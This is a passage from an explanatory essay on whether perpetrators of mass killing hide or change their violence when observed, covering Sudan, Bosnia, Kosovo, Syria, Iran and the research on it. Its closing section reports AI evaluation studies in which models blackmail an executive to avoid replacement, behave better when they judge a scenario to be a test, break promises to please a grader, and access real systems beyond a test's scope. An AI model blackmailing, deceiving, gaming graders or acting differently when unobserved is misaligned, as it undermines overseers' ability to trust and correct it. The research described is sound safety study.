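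An organisation's members also want different things. RUSI's *New videos show executions after RSF militia takes key Sudan city* (2025) describes the RSF's manpower as a "messy confederation" of hired militias, local allies and opportunists. In El Fasher, the fighters who filmed got much of the praise, while the leaders who wanted recognition as a government faced much of the backlash. That would explain why the RSF both produced the videos and promised to investigate them, though the promises may have been insincere.

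Hiding is therefore evidence of which audience a killer depends on, and we have no reason to expect it of killers in general. The same regime can hide its killing and also publicise its intentions, as the Nazi regime did when Hitler publicly threatened the Jews. More attention does not always mean fewer deaths, because an admiring audience gives a killer another reason to kill. One survivor told Reuters that Abu Lulu made ten children chant RSF slogans while he filmed them, and then shot them. He might have killed them without a camera, but he would have had no reason to make them chant.

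## Why do killers who hold power dig up and move the dead?

Killers who hold power move bodies when they expect outsiders to reach the graves. The Bosnian Serb army did so in 1995, the Serbian police in 1999 and the Assad government in Syria from 2019. All three controlled the land where the victims lay, and the victims were already dead, so the secrecy must have been meant for someone else. Fear of prosecution explains most of what was done in Bosnia and perhaps in Kosovo. It explains less in Syria, where the government seems to have wanted foreign recognition.

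### Srebrenica's secondary graves

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the United Nations had declared a safe area. Within days, its soldiers and the Bosnian Serb police executed most of the 7,000 to 8,000 Muslim men and boys who died there, and used earth-moving machines to bury them near the execution sites.

The army kept the Red Cross and the UN refugee agency away from the places where it held prisoners, but around 17 July survivors reached government territory and described the executions. On 10 August Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council eight reconnaissance photographs. The Independent reported that some showed a field before and after somebody had disturbed the soil.

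That evening the Council demanded access to the area. At the UN Security Council's *3564th Meeting* (1995), the Czech delegate compared the reports with Katyn and promised that an international tribunal would try everyone responsible. He meant the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN had set up in The Hague in 1993. Albright complained that the world's good opinion appeared to "mean little" to the Bosnian Serb leaders.

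Five weeks later their army began preparing to move the bodies. General Ratko Mladić signed an order on 14 September that gave one brigade five tonnes of fuel for "engineering works", according to ICTY (2005), the judgment on two officers who had served near Srebrenica. In September and October soldiers and civilian workers dug up the bodies with excavators and loaders, and trucks took them to more remote sites. The ICTY judges who tried General Radislav Krstić found in 2001 that the army had disturbed eight of the 14 original graves exhumed by then.

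Momir Nikolić, the intelligence officer who organised the moving of bodies around the town of Bratunac, testified that the work involved too many people and vehicles to keep secret. The trucks drove through the town, where one resident smelled them from his room and heard the next day that children had seen human legs in the street. Nikolić still used a euphemism among colleagues, calling the work "sanitation" at a brigade meeting on 16 October, according to the minutes.

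Investigators first reached the area in January 1996, after the Dayton peace agreement. They realised from tyre tracks and soil samples that someone had opened the graves. Aerial images showed fresh digging elsewhere at the same time, which led them to some of the new graves. One of these contained green glass and bottle labels, which linked it to a grave beside a bottling factory at Kozluk. The digging machines had torn the bodies apart and mixed the remains, so the army did succeed in making the victims harder to count and identify.

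In court, however, the reburials helped the prosecution. Krstić's forensic expert argued that some of the dead had died in combat. The judges replied that the army would not have needed such extreme measures if most of the dead had been killed that way. They also concluded that growing international scrutiny had "undoubtedly prompted" the reburials. They cited no order that gave this reason, but the timing supports their conclusion.

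But the army did not move the graves that Albright had made public. Her photographs pointed to sites near Nova Kasaba and Konjević Polje, and the five burial sites that the judges found had been disturbed were all elsewhere. The army may have thought it useless to empty a grave that was already in the newspapers. There had also been heavy fighting around both places, and investigators later found few blindfolds or bound wrists in some of the graves there, so the army could have passed off those dead as soldiers killed in battle. It seems to have treated the photographs as a warning about its other graves.

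### From Kosovo to Batajnica

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Albanians, the majority in the Serbian province of Kosovo. Serbian forces were killing and expelling them. That April, fishermen in eastern Serbia found a freezer truck in the Danube with about 80 bodies inside, according to IWPR's *Serb Police Accused of Cover-Up*. A police chief later testified that senior officials had told him to find somewhere to bury the bodies.

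The truck was part of a larger operation. From the second week of April, trucks made at least six trips carrying the bodies of Kosovo Albanians to a police centre at Batajnica, near Belgrade and more than 400 kilometres from the killing sites, according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *ICTY, Djordjevic handed 27-year sentence*. The judges accepted figures of 744 bodies at Batajnica, 61 at another site, Petrovo Selo, and 84 from Lake Perućac, according to SENSE, which covered the tribunal's trials. *Unpunished concealment of more than 900 bodies in mass graves in Serbia*, by the Humanitarian Law Center, a human rights organisation in Belgrade, gives a higher total.

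The real figure could be higher. A participant who spoke to American RadioWorks for *The Promise of Justice* said that the men collected only the bodies of civilians, gave priority to women and children, and burned most of the bodies in smelters and steelworks. This is only one man's account, but the selection he describes makes sense, because Serbia could claim that a dead man of military age had been a guerrilla but could not say the same of a child.

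In 2017 the Humanitarian Law Center said it had proof that President Slobodan Milošević ordered the operation to avoid prosecution in The Hague, according to Prishtina Insight. The first trucks reached Batajnica weeks before the tribunal indicted him in late May 1999, but he had good reason to expect its investigators, who had been exhuming the Srebrenica graves since 1996. NATO troops might let them into Kosovo next. The bodies may have been sent to police land deep inside Serbia because of what had happened in Bosnia, where the Bosnian Serb army reburied its victims in territory that a peace agreement soon opened to foreigners.

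Batajnica was a safe hiding place only while Milošević controlled the police, and he lost power in October 2000. Humanitarian Law Center's *List of Items Discovered in Mass Graves in Serbia* (2013) records that forensic experts from Belgrade exhumed the first grave there from 12 to 27 June 2001 while investigators from the tribunal watched. On 28 June the Serbian government sent Milošević to The Hague.

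The operation to move the bodies was meant to keep officials out of court, but it helped to convict one of them, the police general Vlastimir Đorđević. He received 27 years in prison, which the appeal judges reduced to 18. The Humanitarian Law Center reports that these judges regarded his key role in moving the bodies as an especially important part of his contribution to the campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. When the Center published its findings in 2017, Serbian courts had held nobody responsible for the concealment.

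### From Qutayfah to the desert

From about 2012, the Syrian army used a site at Qutayfah, on the outskirts of Damascus, to bury people who had died in prisons, in military hospitals or in battle. The former head of the town council estimated that the site held 60,000 to 80,000 bodies by the end of 2018. An activist released photographs of it in 2014, and its exact location became public a few years later through court testimony and press reports.

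The government then moved the entire grave. Nobody abroad noticed until the Reuters journalists Michael, Dalatey and colleagues (2025) described the operation in *Assad government secretly moved mass grave to cover up killings, investigation finds*. Six to eight trucks drove from Qutayfah to a military base in the desert near Dhumair, more than an hour away, on four nights nearly every week from February 2019 to April 2021. The reporters interviewed 13 people with direct knowledge of the work and studied hundreds of satellite images. All 16 trenches they had identified at Qutayfah were empty, and there were at least 34 new ones at Dhumair. A longer Reuters report, carried in Arab News' *Assad-era plot to hide thousands of Syria's dead* (2025), gives a total of about 2,600 truck journeys. Nobody has excavated the new site, so "tens of thousands" of bodies is an estimate based on the size of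 the trucks and trenches.

Reuters' main source on the motive is a former Republican Guard officer who worked in the presidential palace. He said that in 2018 Russian intelligence officers told Bashar al-Assad that his allies were working to end his isolation, and advised him to hide the evidence of arrests, mass graves and chemical attacks. Late that year Assad discussed the graves with four military and intelligence chiefs. One of them, Kamal Hassan, suggested removing the bodies from Qutayfah. The officer said most who heard the idea thought it was crazy, but Assad approved. When the work was over, Hassan told him, "We want guests to come and find the country clean."

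Reuters found no document that mentions the operation, and Russia's foreign intelligence service declined to comment. But people much lower down had heard similar reasons. The colonel in charge, Mazen Ismandar, told the drivers that the old site had been exposed. A mechanic, Ahmed Ghazal, recalled a driver saying that the bodies had to be moved before Syria opened to international scrutiny. As in El Fasher, removing the bodies could at least make the number of dead much harder to prove.

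Ismandar banned phones and forbade the drivers to leave their cabs, on pain of death. But the old trucks broke down. Soldiers took them to Ghazal's garage, where a decaying hand fell on one of his apprentices, and later called Ghazal out to Dhumair to repair a truck there. Residents near both sites recognised the smell. All these people stayed quiet out of fear until Assad fell in December 2024. Even then, journalists who visited Qutayfah that month, including some from Reuters, did not report that it was empty. Ghazal led the reporters to the new site in 2025. By that December soldiers were guarding it and the police had opened an investigation, according to L'Orient Today's *Assad-era mass grave revealed, criminal investigation opens*. The commission for missing persons plans exhumations for 2027.

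### Is fear of prosecution enough?

Fear of prosecution explains the paperwork well. The Bosnian Serb fuel order mentioned engineering, and the written Syrian orders described a delivery of dirt and sand to a building site. Prosecutors look for such papers, which diplomats and journalists rarely see. A commander of a Syrian paramilitary force told Reuters that nobody would find anything issued in Assad's name about the graves, because Assad knew a reckoning would come and "wanted to keep his hands clean".

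In Bosnia, fear of prosecution could fully explain why the killers moved the bodies. Diplomats had threatened individual leaders with trial by an existing court, and the digging began within weeks. Mladić perhaps had less to lose, since the tribunal had indicted him in July for earlier crimes, but his subordinates had a great deal to lose. The Bosnian Serb leaders also faced peace talks that autumn, and proof of a massacre would have weakened their position, so even here fear of the court may not have been the only reason.

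Removing bodies from Kosovo would have been useful to Milošević even without a tribunal. NATO justified its bombing by citing Serbian abuses, so every body that investigators failed to find weakened NATO's case. After the war, some commentators accused NATO of exaggerating the killings, and FindLaw reported that the discovery of the graves in Serbia might settle the matter. It is uncertain whether Milošević intended to create this doubt or merely benefited from it.

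The timing in Syria is hardest to explain by fear of prosecution alone. In 2014, when the activist published the photographs, Assad was in a war he might lose, and he could have been put on trial if he lost. Yet he went on filling the grave for four more years. He emptied it when he was close to victory and protected by Russia, which in 2014 had vetoed referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. By late 2018 he probably had less reason to fear prosecution than before, and he had more to gain from receiving visitors. The grave's exact location had also become public by then, which may have affected the timing, and European courts were beginning to pursue his officials. Still, the wish to end his isolation fits the dates better.

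The operation was meant to protect Assad's reputation, but nothing in the evidence suggests he felt shame. He wanted foreign governments to recognize him and lift sanctions, and a clean site was a means to both. It probably didn't help him much. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, but its members had known about his prisons for years.

### What a moved grave can show

Once the victims are dead, the decision model used earlier has to change. The killer already has whatever he gained from the killing, so B no longer matters, and he can't choose to refrain. Suppose that an undisturbed grave leads to exposure with probability q and a moved one with probability r, and that moving it costs m. Moving the grave pays if m + rA < qA, or

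A > m/(q − r).

Moving a grave creates witnesses and tyre tracks, so r, the chance of exposure after a move, may be quite high. Suppose r is 0.5 and m, the burden of moving the grave, is 4. If few outsiders suspect anything and q, the chance of exposure if the grave stays where it is, is 0.2, digging makes exposure more likely and the killer is better off leaving the grave alone. If photographs or the prospect of inspectors raise q to 0.7, he is better off moving it whenever A, the harm exposure would do him, is above 20. This would explain why the Bosnian Serb army waited until September, and why Assad's colleagues could find the plan crazy and still carry it out.

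In the earlier example the killing was worth 10, so a government facing a penalty above 20 would not have killed openly. An ordinary hidden killing implied only that A was above 5. A moved grave can therefore be stronger evidence that the killer is sensitive to an audience, but it reflects his fear when he moved the bodies. The penalty may have looked much smaller when he decided to kill.

That seems to have happened at Srebrenica. Richard Butler, a military analyst who testified for the prosecution, said that thousands of living prisoners under UN or Red Cross supervision would have been the "ultimate bargaining chip". The army killed the men anyway, even though the tribunal was already two years old, and two months later it used scarce fuel to hide the bodies.

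None of the three operations saved lives, and the killing in Kosovo continued after the first truckloads of bodies had left. Among the decomposed bodies at Dhumair, Ghazal saw some that looked freshly dead, though Reuters could not establish where those came from.

Observers at Srebrenica may have protected a few prisoners, all wounded men, by being there while the men were still alive. A UN officer stayed at the hospital in Bratunac, where the army had put more than 50 of them. The judges in Krstić's case thought the army might have treated the wounded properly to avoid suspicion abroad. On 17 and 18 July the Red Cross evacuated 65 wounded men from the area, and the army kept another 23 as prisoners of war.

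## Does being watched reduce killing or only move it out of sight?

Public criticism may lead governments to kill fewer people, but the effect in the available studies is small and uncertain. There is better evidence that attention affects when governments use violence and how openly. This makes restraint hard to measure, because a government that hides its killing better can appear to be killing less.

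### Criticism during a mass killing

Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse!*, studied genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) that were under way between 1976 and 2008. Using a regression method for outcomes in ranked categories, he found that the killing was less severe when Amnesty International, the news media of the global North or the UN Commission on Human Rights had publicised it. Krain argues that perpetrators reduce the killing to save their reputation, ease pressure from other states and escape attention. The wish to escape attention could equally lead them to hide the killing better.

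In 2020 Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman studied whether the effect of intervention in mass atrocities depends on who the victims are. They separated atrocities from 1975 to 2008 into politicides and killings of ethnic and other identity groups, according to Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*. To measure naming and shaming, they counted Amnesty's reports and press releases on each country per year. In a hypothetical politicide, one Amnesty report raised the chance of the killing easing, from 63 to 66.5 per cent. They found no such effect for identity-based killing, where only military intervention against the perpetrators seemed to help, raising the chance from 16.5 to 22 per cent.

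So most politicides would have eased anyway, and one report would make the difference in about one case in 29, which still makes a report worth writing. Broache and Cronin-Furman suggest that perpetrators respond to criticism only if they are somewhat willing to compromise with their opponents, which is less likely when they see their opponents' identity as the problem. They could not test this explanation. It fits Germany's refusal to stop murdering Jews, but Horthy stopped the deportations from Hungary after the 1944 press campaign, when his critics could also bomb his capital.

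Both studies are hard to interpret because campaigners choose which countries to write about. If Amnesty publishes most when a massacre is at its worst, the killing is likely to fall afterwards whatever Amnesty does. Its researchers may also learn more about countries whose governments are already less ruthless. And a count of all the reports on a country includes some that have nothing to do with the massacre.

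The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's research review, *Naming and shaming*, covers 23 reports. Only two deal with mass atrocities, and the rest deal with related outcomes such as civilian deaths in war and human rights violations. The findings are mixed, and there is little evidence on what makes a naming-and-shaming campaign succeed.

### Which critics a government listens to

The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues on the University of Chicago's podcast Big Brains that most criticism comes from governments with little influence over the target. Governments rarely criticise their partners, because a quarrel would damage the relationship, but they criticise rivals freely. A rival has no valuable relationship to withdraw, and its criticism looks like a political attack. Terman tested this with the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states recommend human rights reforms to one another.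 States accepted recommendations from friends more often than substantively identical ones from other states, though accepting a recommendation commits a government to very little.

Criticism can also make abuses worse. When Western countries condemned a Ugandan law against homosexuality in 2014, President Yoweri Museveni could not back down without seeming to give in to former colonial powers, and some reporters observed more abuse of gay people. Terman also ran an experiment in which Americans read about a campaign against criminal justice abuses in either other countries or the United States. Those who read about the campaign against the United States were less willing to donate, became more nationalistic and rated the American record more highly.

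None of this evidence concerns mass killing, where governments have much more to hide and the stakes for victims are much higher. But it suggests that the same report could restrain one government and help another rally its supporters.

Studies of massacres already under way also leave out any government that held back from the start. *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (Stanton 2016) looks for such restraint, using data on conflicts from 1989 to 2010 and case studies of six countries. Many governments and rebel groups largely avoided attacking civilians. Stanton argues that they did so on purpose, because they depended on support at home or wanted diplomatic backing abroad.

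This kind of restraint supports the argument from concealment because the people concerned survived. However, a rebel group with many civilian supporters already has less reason to attack civilians, and it also has a better chance of recognition. The wish for recognition also doesn't always prevent killing. The RSF announced its own government three months before its fighters massacred civilians in El Fasher.

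### Attacks timed to the news

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, tested whether the two sides in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict attacked when Americans were busy with other news. They compared daily records of attacks from 2000 to 2011 with the evening news on three American television networks. Because a crisis elsewhere in the Middle East might affect both the news and the fighting, they used political and sports calendars to list predictable events that filled the news but were unrelated to the conflict, such as primaries and presidential inaugurations.

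Israeli forces attacked on 53.2 per cent of the days before predictable major news events and on 38.7 per cent of other days, according to Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. The pattern held only for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, and not for targeted killings, which the army considered too urgent to postpone. In a 2015 draft, Durante and Zhuravskaya found the pattern only after the Palestinian uprising of 2000–05, when less intense fighting gave commanders more choice of dates.

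The army timed its attacks to the next day's news, apparently to avoid the most emotional coverage rather than all coverage. Same-day and next-day reports were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports were much more likely to include scenes of funerals and interviews with relatives. Moshe Ya'alon, the army's incoming chief of staff, described similar reasoning in June 2002: "We schedule helicopter operations for after dark so they cannot be photographed easily."

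Palestinian attacks showed no such timing. Foreign coverage could reduce sympathy for the Palestinians, but coverage at home could help the armed groups recruit. Several factions also acted separately. Broadcasts can also increase killing directly. Zhuravskaya cites an estimate by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott that RTLM, the Rwandan radio station, persuaded 51,000 people to take part in the genocide.

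The Israeli findings concern military strikes in a long conflict, not mass killing. They are good evidence that an army can respond to a distant audience, because American primaries have no other obvious connection with shelling in Gaza. But they do not show that the audience saved anyone. Durante and Zhuravskaya estimate that planners would drop a marginal attack on a given day if they expected its coverage to be among the longest fifth, though they could still carry it out on another day.

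### When hiding gets cheaper

Human rights organisations recorded the Israeli strikes whatever was on American television. When a government can hide the violence itself, the records change along with its behaviour. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, a paper they have since revised, model this with three players: activists, a regime and the general public. Repression in their sense includes killing, but also torture, covert surveillance and trials on invented charges. The model has four steps:

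1. The activists decide whether to organise against the regime.
2. If they organise, the regime learns whether their success would help or harm the public. It can then give in to them, repress them openly, or repress them secretly at an extra cost.
3. The public notices concessions and open repression. If it sees neither, it cannot tell whether nobody organised or the regime hid what it did.
4. The public decides whether to protest. A protest succeeds only if activists have organised and the regime has not given in.

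Open repression is risky for the regime because the public learns from it that there is a movement to join. If repression is easy enough to hide, the regime therefore represses every group that organises and conceals the repression. If repression is too hard to hide, the regime openly represses all the groups whose success would harm the public, but gives in to some of those whose success would help.

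Let g be the probability that activists organise, q the probability that their success would help the public, and h the probability that hiding is cheap enough. Let k be the rate at which the regime openly represses helpful groups, as a fraction of the rate for harmful ones. Then:

- hidden repression = gh
- visible repression = g(1 − h)(1 − q + kq)

Total repression is the sum of the two. With invented values of g = 0.5, q = 0.6 and k = 0.5, the probabilities are:

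| Chance that hiding is cheap enough (h) | Hidden repression | Visible repression | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10% | 28% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 7% | 47% |

Someone who saw only open repression would conclude that repression had fallen by three-quarters, although the total had risen by almost a quarter. This example keeps g fixed, but in the full model activists organise less often if they expect more repression. Titova and colleagues allow for this in their simulations and still find that open and total repression move in opposite directions.

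The total rises because, when repression is easier to hide, the regime not only moves some of it out of sight but also represses some groups that it would otherwise have given in to. These groups account for the nine extra percentage points. So visibility does restrain this regime, as the argument from concealment requires. But the regime fears its own public, which could overthrow it, rather than foreign critics, who rarely have that power.

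The trends can also reverse. If human rights groups get better at detecting secret violence, that violence becomes harder to hide, and visible repression may rise while the total falls. Better monitoring could therefore make a country look worse while reducing the violence there.

### Brazil and Russia

Titova and colleagues looked for this pattern in Brazil under military rule, from 1964 to 1979. The regime instructed its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks", and it buried victims in secret graves or threw them into the ocean. The researchers measured hidden repression by the number of political killings per year, which a national truth commission reported in 2014, and visible repression by the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that the censors banned. The two had a correlation of −0.45, so years with more hidden killing tended to have less censorship.

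This is weak evidence of substitution, because the correlation rests on at most 16 yearly observations and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Banning a book also does not serve the same purpose as killing a guerrilla. The regime killed most in the early 1970s, when it was fighting armed groups, and censored books more heavily later in the decade, after it had largely destroyed those groups, so the shift may simply reflect a change in its opponents.

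The researchers estimated repression in Russia for each month from 2020 to 2025. They counted the days on which a conflict database recorded state violence against civilians, and used data on the public's view of the opposition from a polling firm with links to the government. Visible repression rose, but their index of total repression, which also counts activists who stay silent out of fear, was close to its maximum throughout. They infer that Russia was about as repressive in 2020 as in 2024 but hid more of its repression in 2020.

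The formula makes a result like this almost inevitable. The index is

R = 1 − v(q − q′)/(1 − q),

where v is the share of days with visible repression, and q and q′ are the opposition's approval before and after it. Suppose approval falls from 30 to 28 per cent in a month with visible repression on 40 per cent of the days. R is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.02/0.7, or about 0.99. Approval would have to fall very sharply to bring the index down much. A month with no visible repression at all scores exactly 1, so the index cannot distinguish a tolerant government from a perfectly secretive one. Titova and colleagues call the Russian estimates a proof of concept, and that is as much as they can support.

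### What happens to studies that count visible deaths

The warning about measurement holds even if the Russian index does not. Suppose a government kills 1,000 people a year and outsiders learn of 800 of them. After a campaign against it, the government still kills 1,000, but outsiders learn of only 400. A researcher would conclude that the campaign had halved the killing. If the campaign instead brought in investigators who found 950 of the dead, the researcher would conclude that it had increased the killing.

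Better hiding could easily explain an improvement of 3.5 percentage points, but probably not a large fall in deaths, because a whole genocide is hard to hide and later investigators often correct the early counts. A partial count can mislead much more. Anyone counting only the patients gassed in the T4 programme would wrongly conclude that the killing of disabled Germans had ended in August 1941.

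Governments can also profit from such errors. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses Freedom House's ratings when it decides which countries are eligible for assistance, and those ratings rely on what analysts can find out. A government could therefore improve its chances of receiving aid by switching from open to secret repression.

### Switching off the internet

If observers restrain killers, cutting off observers should lead to more killing. Internet shutdowns are the closest thing to a test of this, although governments choose when to impose them.

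In *Pulling the plug*, Gohdes (2015) compared documented killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages. The government killed significantly more people around the outages, especially where it was fighting armed opponents. According to EFF, a digital rights organisation, her data covered March 2011 to September 2013, and the violence spiked during the outages but also just before them, when the shutdowns could not yet have caused it.

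Gohdes also tested whether the shutdowns hid massacres. Statisticians can estimate unrecorded deaths from the overlap between independent lists of victims. If two lists of 100 names have 50 in common, there were probably about 200 deaths, 50 of which are on neither list. Gohdes estimated unrecorded deaths before and during the shutdowns and found no systematic change. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, she concludes that the government was not using shutdowns to conceal massacres, or at least that the strategy was not working.

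Gohdes thinks the purpose of the shutdowns was military. Syrian rebels used phones to coordinate attacks, find targets and advise government soldiers on how to defect. Shutdowns are therefore a poor test of whether observers restrain killers, because they weaken the victims' side as well as cutting off witnesses. A working connection made the government's violence easier to record, but it also made opponents easier to find. Where the Syrian government left the internet on and monitored it, its repression was more precisely targeted, according to a CPH Tech Policy Brief on Gohdes's later book.

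Iran shut down its internet during much faster killing in January 2026. Protests over the collapse of the currency had begun on 28 December and spread across the country. The shutdown began on 8 January and also cut off many phone connections, and most Iranians stayed offline for more than two weeks. Ilves (2026), in *بعد ستة أشهر* ("Six Months Later"), writes that the security forces killed thousands of protesters in two days.

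Estimates of the number of people killed in Iran's January 2026 protests differ by a factor of more than ten. The Iranian government counted 3,117 dead, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a monitoring group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, reported more than 36,500 and said it had seen classified documents. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* gives a range of 35,000 to 40,000. HRANA's figure is the safest minimum because the group checks each death individually, but this method misses many people when families are afraid to talk. The toll was still in dispute in July, as Novak (2026) describes in *Six Months After Iran's January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll*.

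The government admitted that a great many people had died when it published a death toll. It relied on interpretive denial, blaming foreign-backed terrorist cells and honouring its own dead as martyrs. In September the national police chief was still accusing detainees of helping hostile countries, and said 6,000 people had been arrested, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). The shutdown could not keep such a large massacre secret, but it made the official death toll much harder to disprove.

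The shutdown also kept protesters from organising and calling for help, as in Syria, so its timing does not show whether that or concealment mattered more. Iran's earlier crackdowns offer a rough comparison. In November 2019 the government cut off the internet for about a week and killed more than 300 people within days, by Amnesty's count. In the protests that began in September 2022 it mostly restricted mobile networks and particular apps, and the group Iran Human Rights counted about 550 deaths over several months. The fastest killing came with the most complete shutdowns. But a government is most likely to shut everything down when it feels most threatened, and it would probably shoot more people at such times even if the internet stayed on.

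## Do AI systems behave differently when they think they are watched?

Some language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave differently when something suggests that they are being tested or will be graded. In one experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional executive about eight times as often after writing that its situation was real as after writing that it was in a test. In another, a model broke a promise 87 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent, when researchers changed only what it had learned about its grader. Ordinary training can produce such responses, so they are not evidence that a model feels shame or fear.

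### How a model comes to respond to a grader

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Later they train it on tasks, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score is meant to measure what the developers want, but training uses only the score, so anything that helps predict it can come to influence what the model does.

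Simpler systems made the same kind of mistake years ago. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a medical system that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. The medical system's response to the hospital is not evidence that it feared the hospital.

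An AI model can learn to behave differently when it sees signs of a test. Tests often resemble one another, with invented companies, conveniently placed evidence and a result that a program can check. If a model earned high scores for careful conduct in such settings, it may be careful when the text looks like a test and less careful elsewhere. Its training text probably also includes articles about AI tests that describe what the testers hoped to see.

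### Blackmail in tests and in "real" deployments

*Agentic misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put 16 models in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had closed off milder options, for instance by implying that the rest of the board was out of reach. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs when it faced replacement and its goals conflicted with the firm's, and in 86 per cent when it faced only replacement. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals.

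The researchers then added an instruction telling Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it wrote that it was in an evaluation 324 times and that the situation was real 107 times. In the other 69 runs, it did not commit to either. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of the runs it had called an evaluation and in 55.1 per cent of those it had called real.

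The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote instead of assigning it a belief, so whatever led it to call the scenario real in a particular run might also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process behind its actions.

A cruder comparison does not require sorting the runs. Even if all 69 undecided runs had ended in blackmail, the model would have blackmailed in about 150 of 500 runs (30 per cent) with the notice, compared with at least 86 per cent without it. So if the rest of the prompt was the same, merely raising the possibility of a test cut the blackmail rate by more than half. Extra time to think probably doesn't explain the drop, because the original prompt already asked the model to deliberate.

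Several models raised ethical objections in their reasoning and then acted against them. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called using the affair "risky and unethical". This is weaker evidence of respect for a norm than the same words in a human diary, because norms against blackmail appear throughout models' training text. Some of the reasoning also concerned secrecy. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed leaving evidence as a drawback of sending a threatening email, then sent one worded so that it could deny the threat.

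In the study's most extreme scenario, the model could leave the executive to die by canceling an emergency alert. Seven of the ten models in the published results did this in more than half the runs. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived. It compared runs the model called "real" with runs it called a "test" only for blackmail, so the study can't show whether a model is less likely to kill when it expects an observer.

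### Two copies of a model with different beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, assigned the beliefs by training models further on invented documents. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

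Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers left the grader's preference out of the prompt because a capable model might otherwise recognise the test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
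| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly sided with the grader against the company's leaders, so it was honest in one condition and dishonest in the other. Across 14 other coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more on average as training progressed, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Højmark and colleagues found that training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

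Training on the documents also made both copies of the earlier version break far fewer promises than that version had before, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more likely in general. This could lower both rates, but it doesn't explain the gap between them. A bigger limitation is that these were unfinished versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe any product in use.

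An audience sometimes made conduct worse, depending on what it rewarded. Fighters in El Fasher performed for comrades who admired killing, and in this experiment the late version of o3 broke promises for a grader that it had learned would reward this.

### When a simulation turned out to be real

A model might also behave worse if it believes a situation is a test, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

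Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, according to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The error explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't show whether they thought those systems were simulated, or whether they would have stopped if they had known the systems were real.

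The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in tests it had deliberately connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being evaluated. If it was awareness, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

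To a model, signs of a test can mean that someone is watching, that the victims are imaginary, or both. Himmler and Talat never had reason to think their victims were imaginary, so a model's behavior in a test is harder to interpret than theirs.

### How far the comparison with killers goes

Højmark and colleagues measure how sensitive a model is to one audience, its grader. They can do this much more directly than a historian can, because a historian cannot give two copies of Miklós Horthy different beliefs about who would win the war and see which of them stopped the deportation trains.

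Their result is also hard to dismiss as a reflex triggered by test-like wording, since both copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had learned from the documents. The blackmail result is easier to explain that way, because Opus 4 may have learned that text containing the word "evaluation" usually continues with good behaviour, without caring about an observer in any real sense.

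The drop in blackmail was restraint, at least within the test. But a model's conduct in front of a presumed examiner resembles the SS's conduct during the Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt. The comparison is unfair to the models because the SS deliberately staged the visit while it was deporting people, whereas a model may behave well in tests without any plan to do otherwise later. It is also too generous to them, because the SS had to paint houses and plant gardens, while a model that recognises a test can adjust its behaviour with almost no effort.

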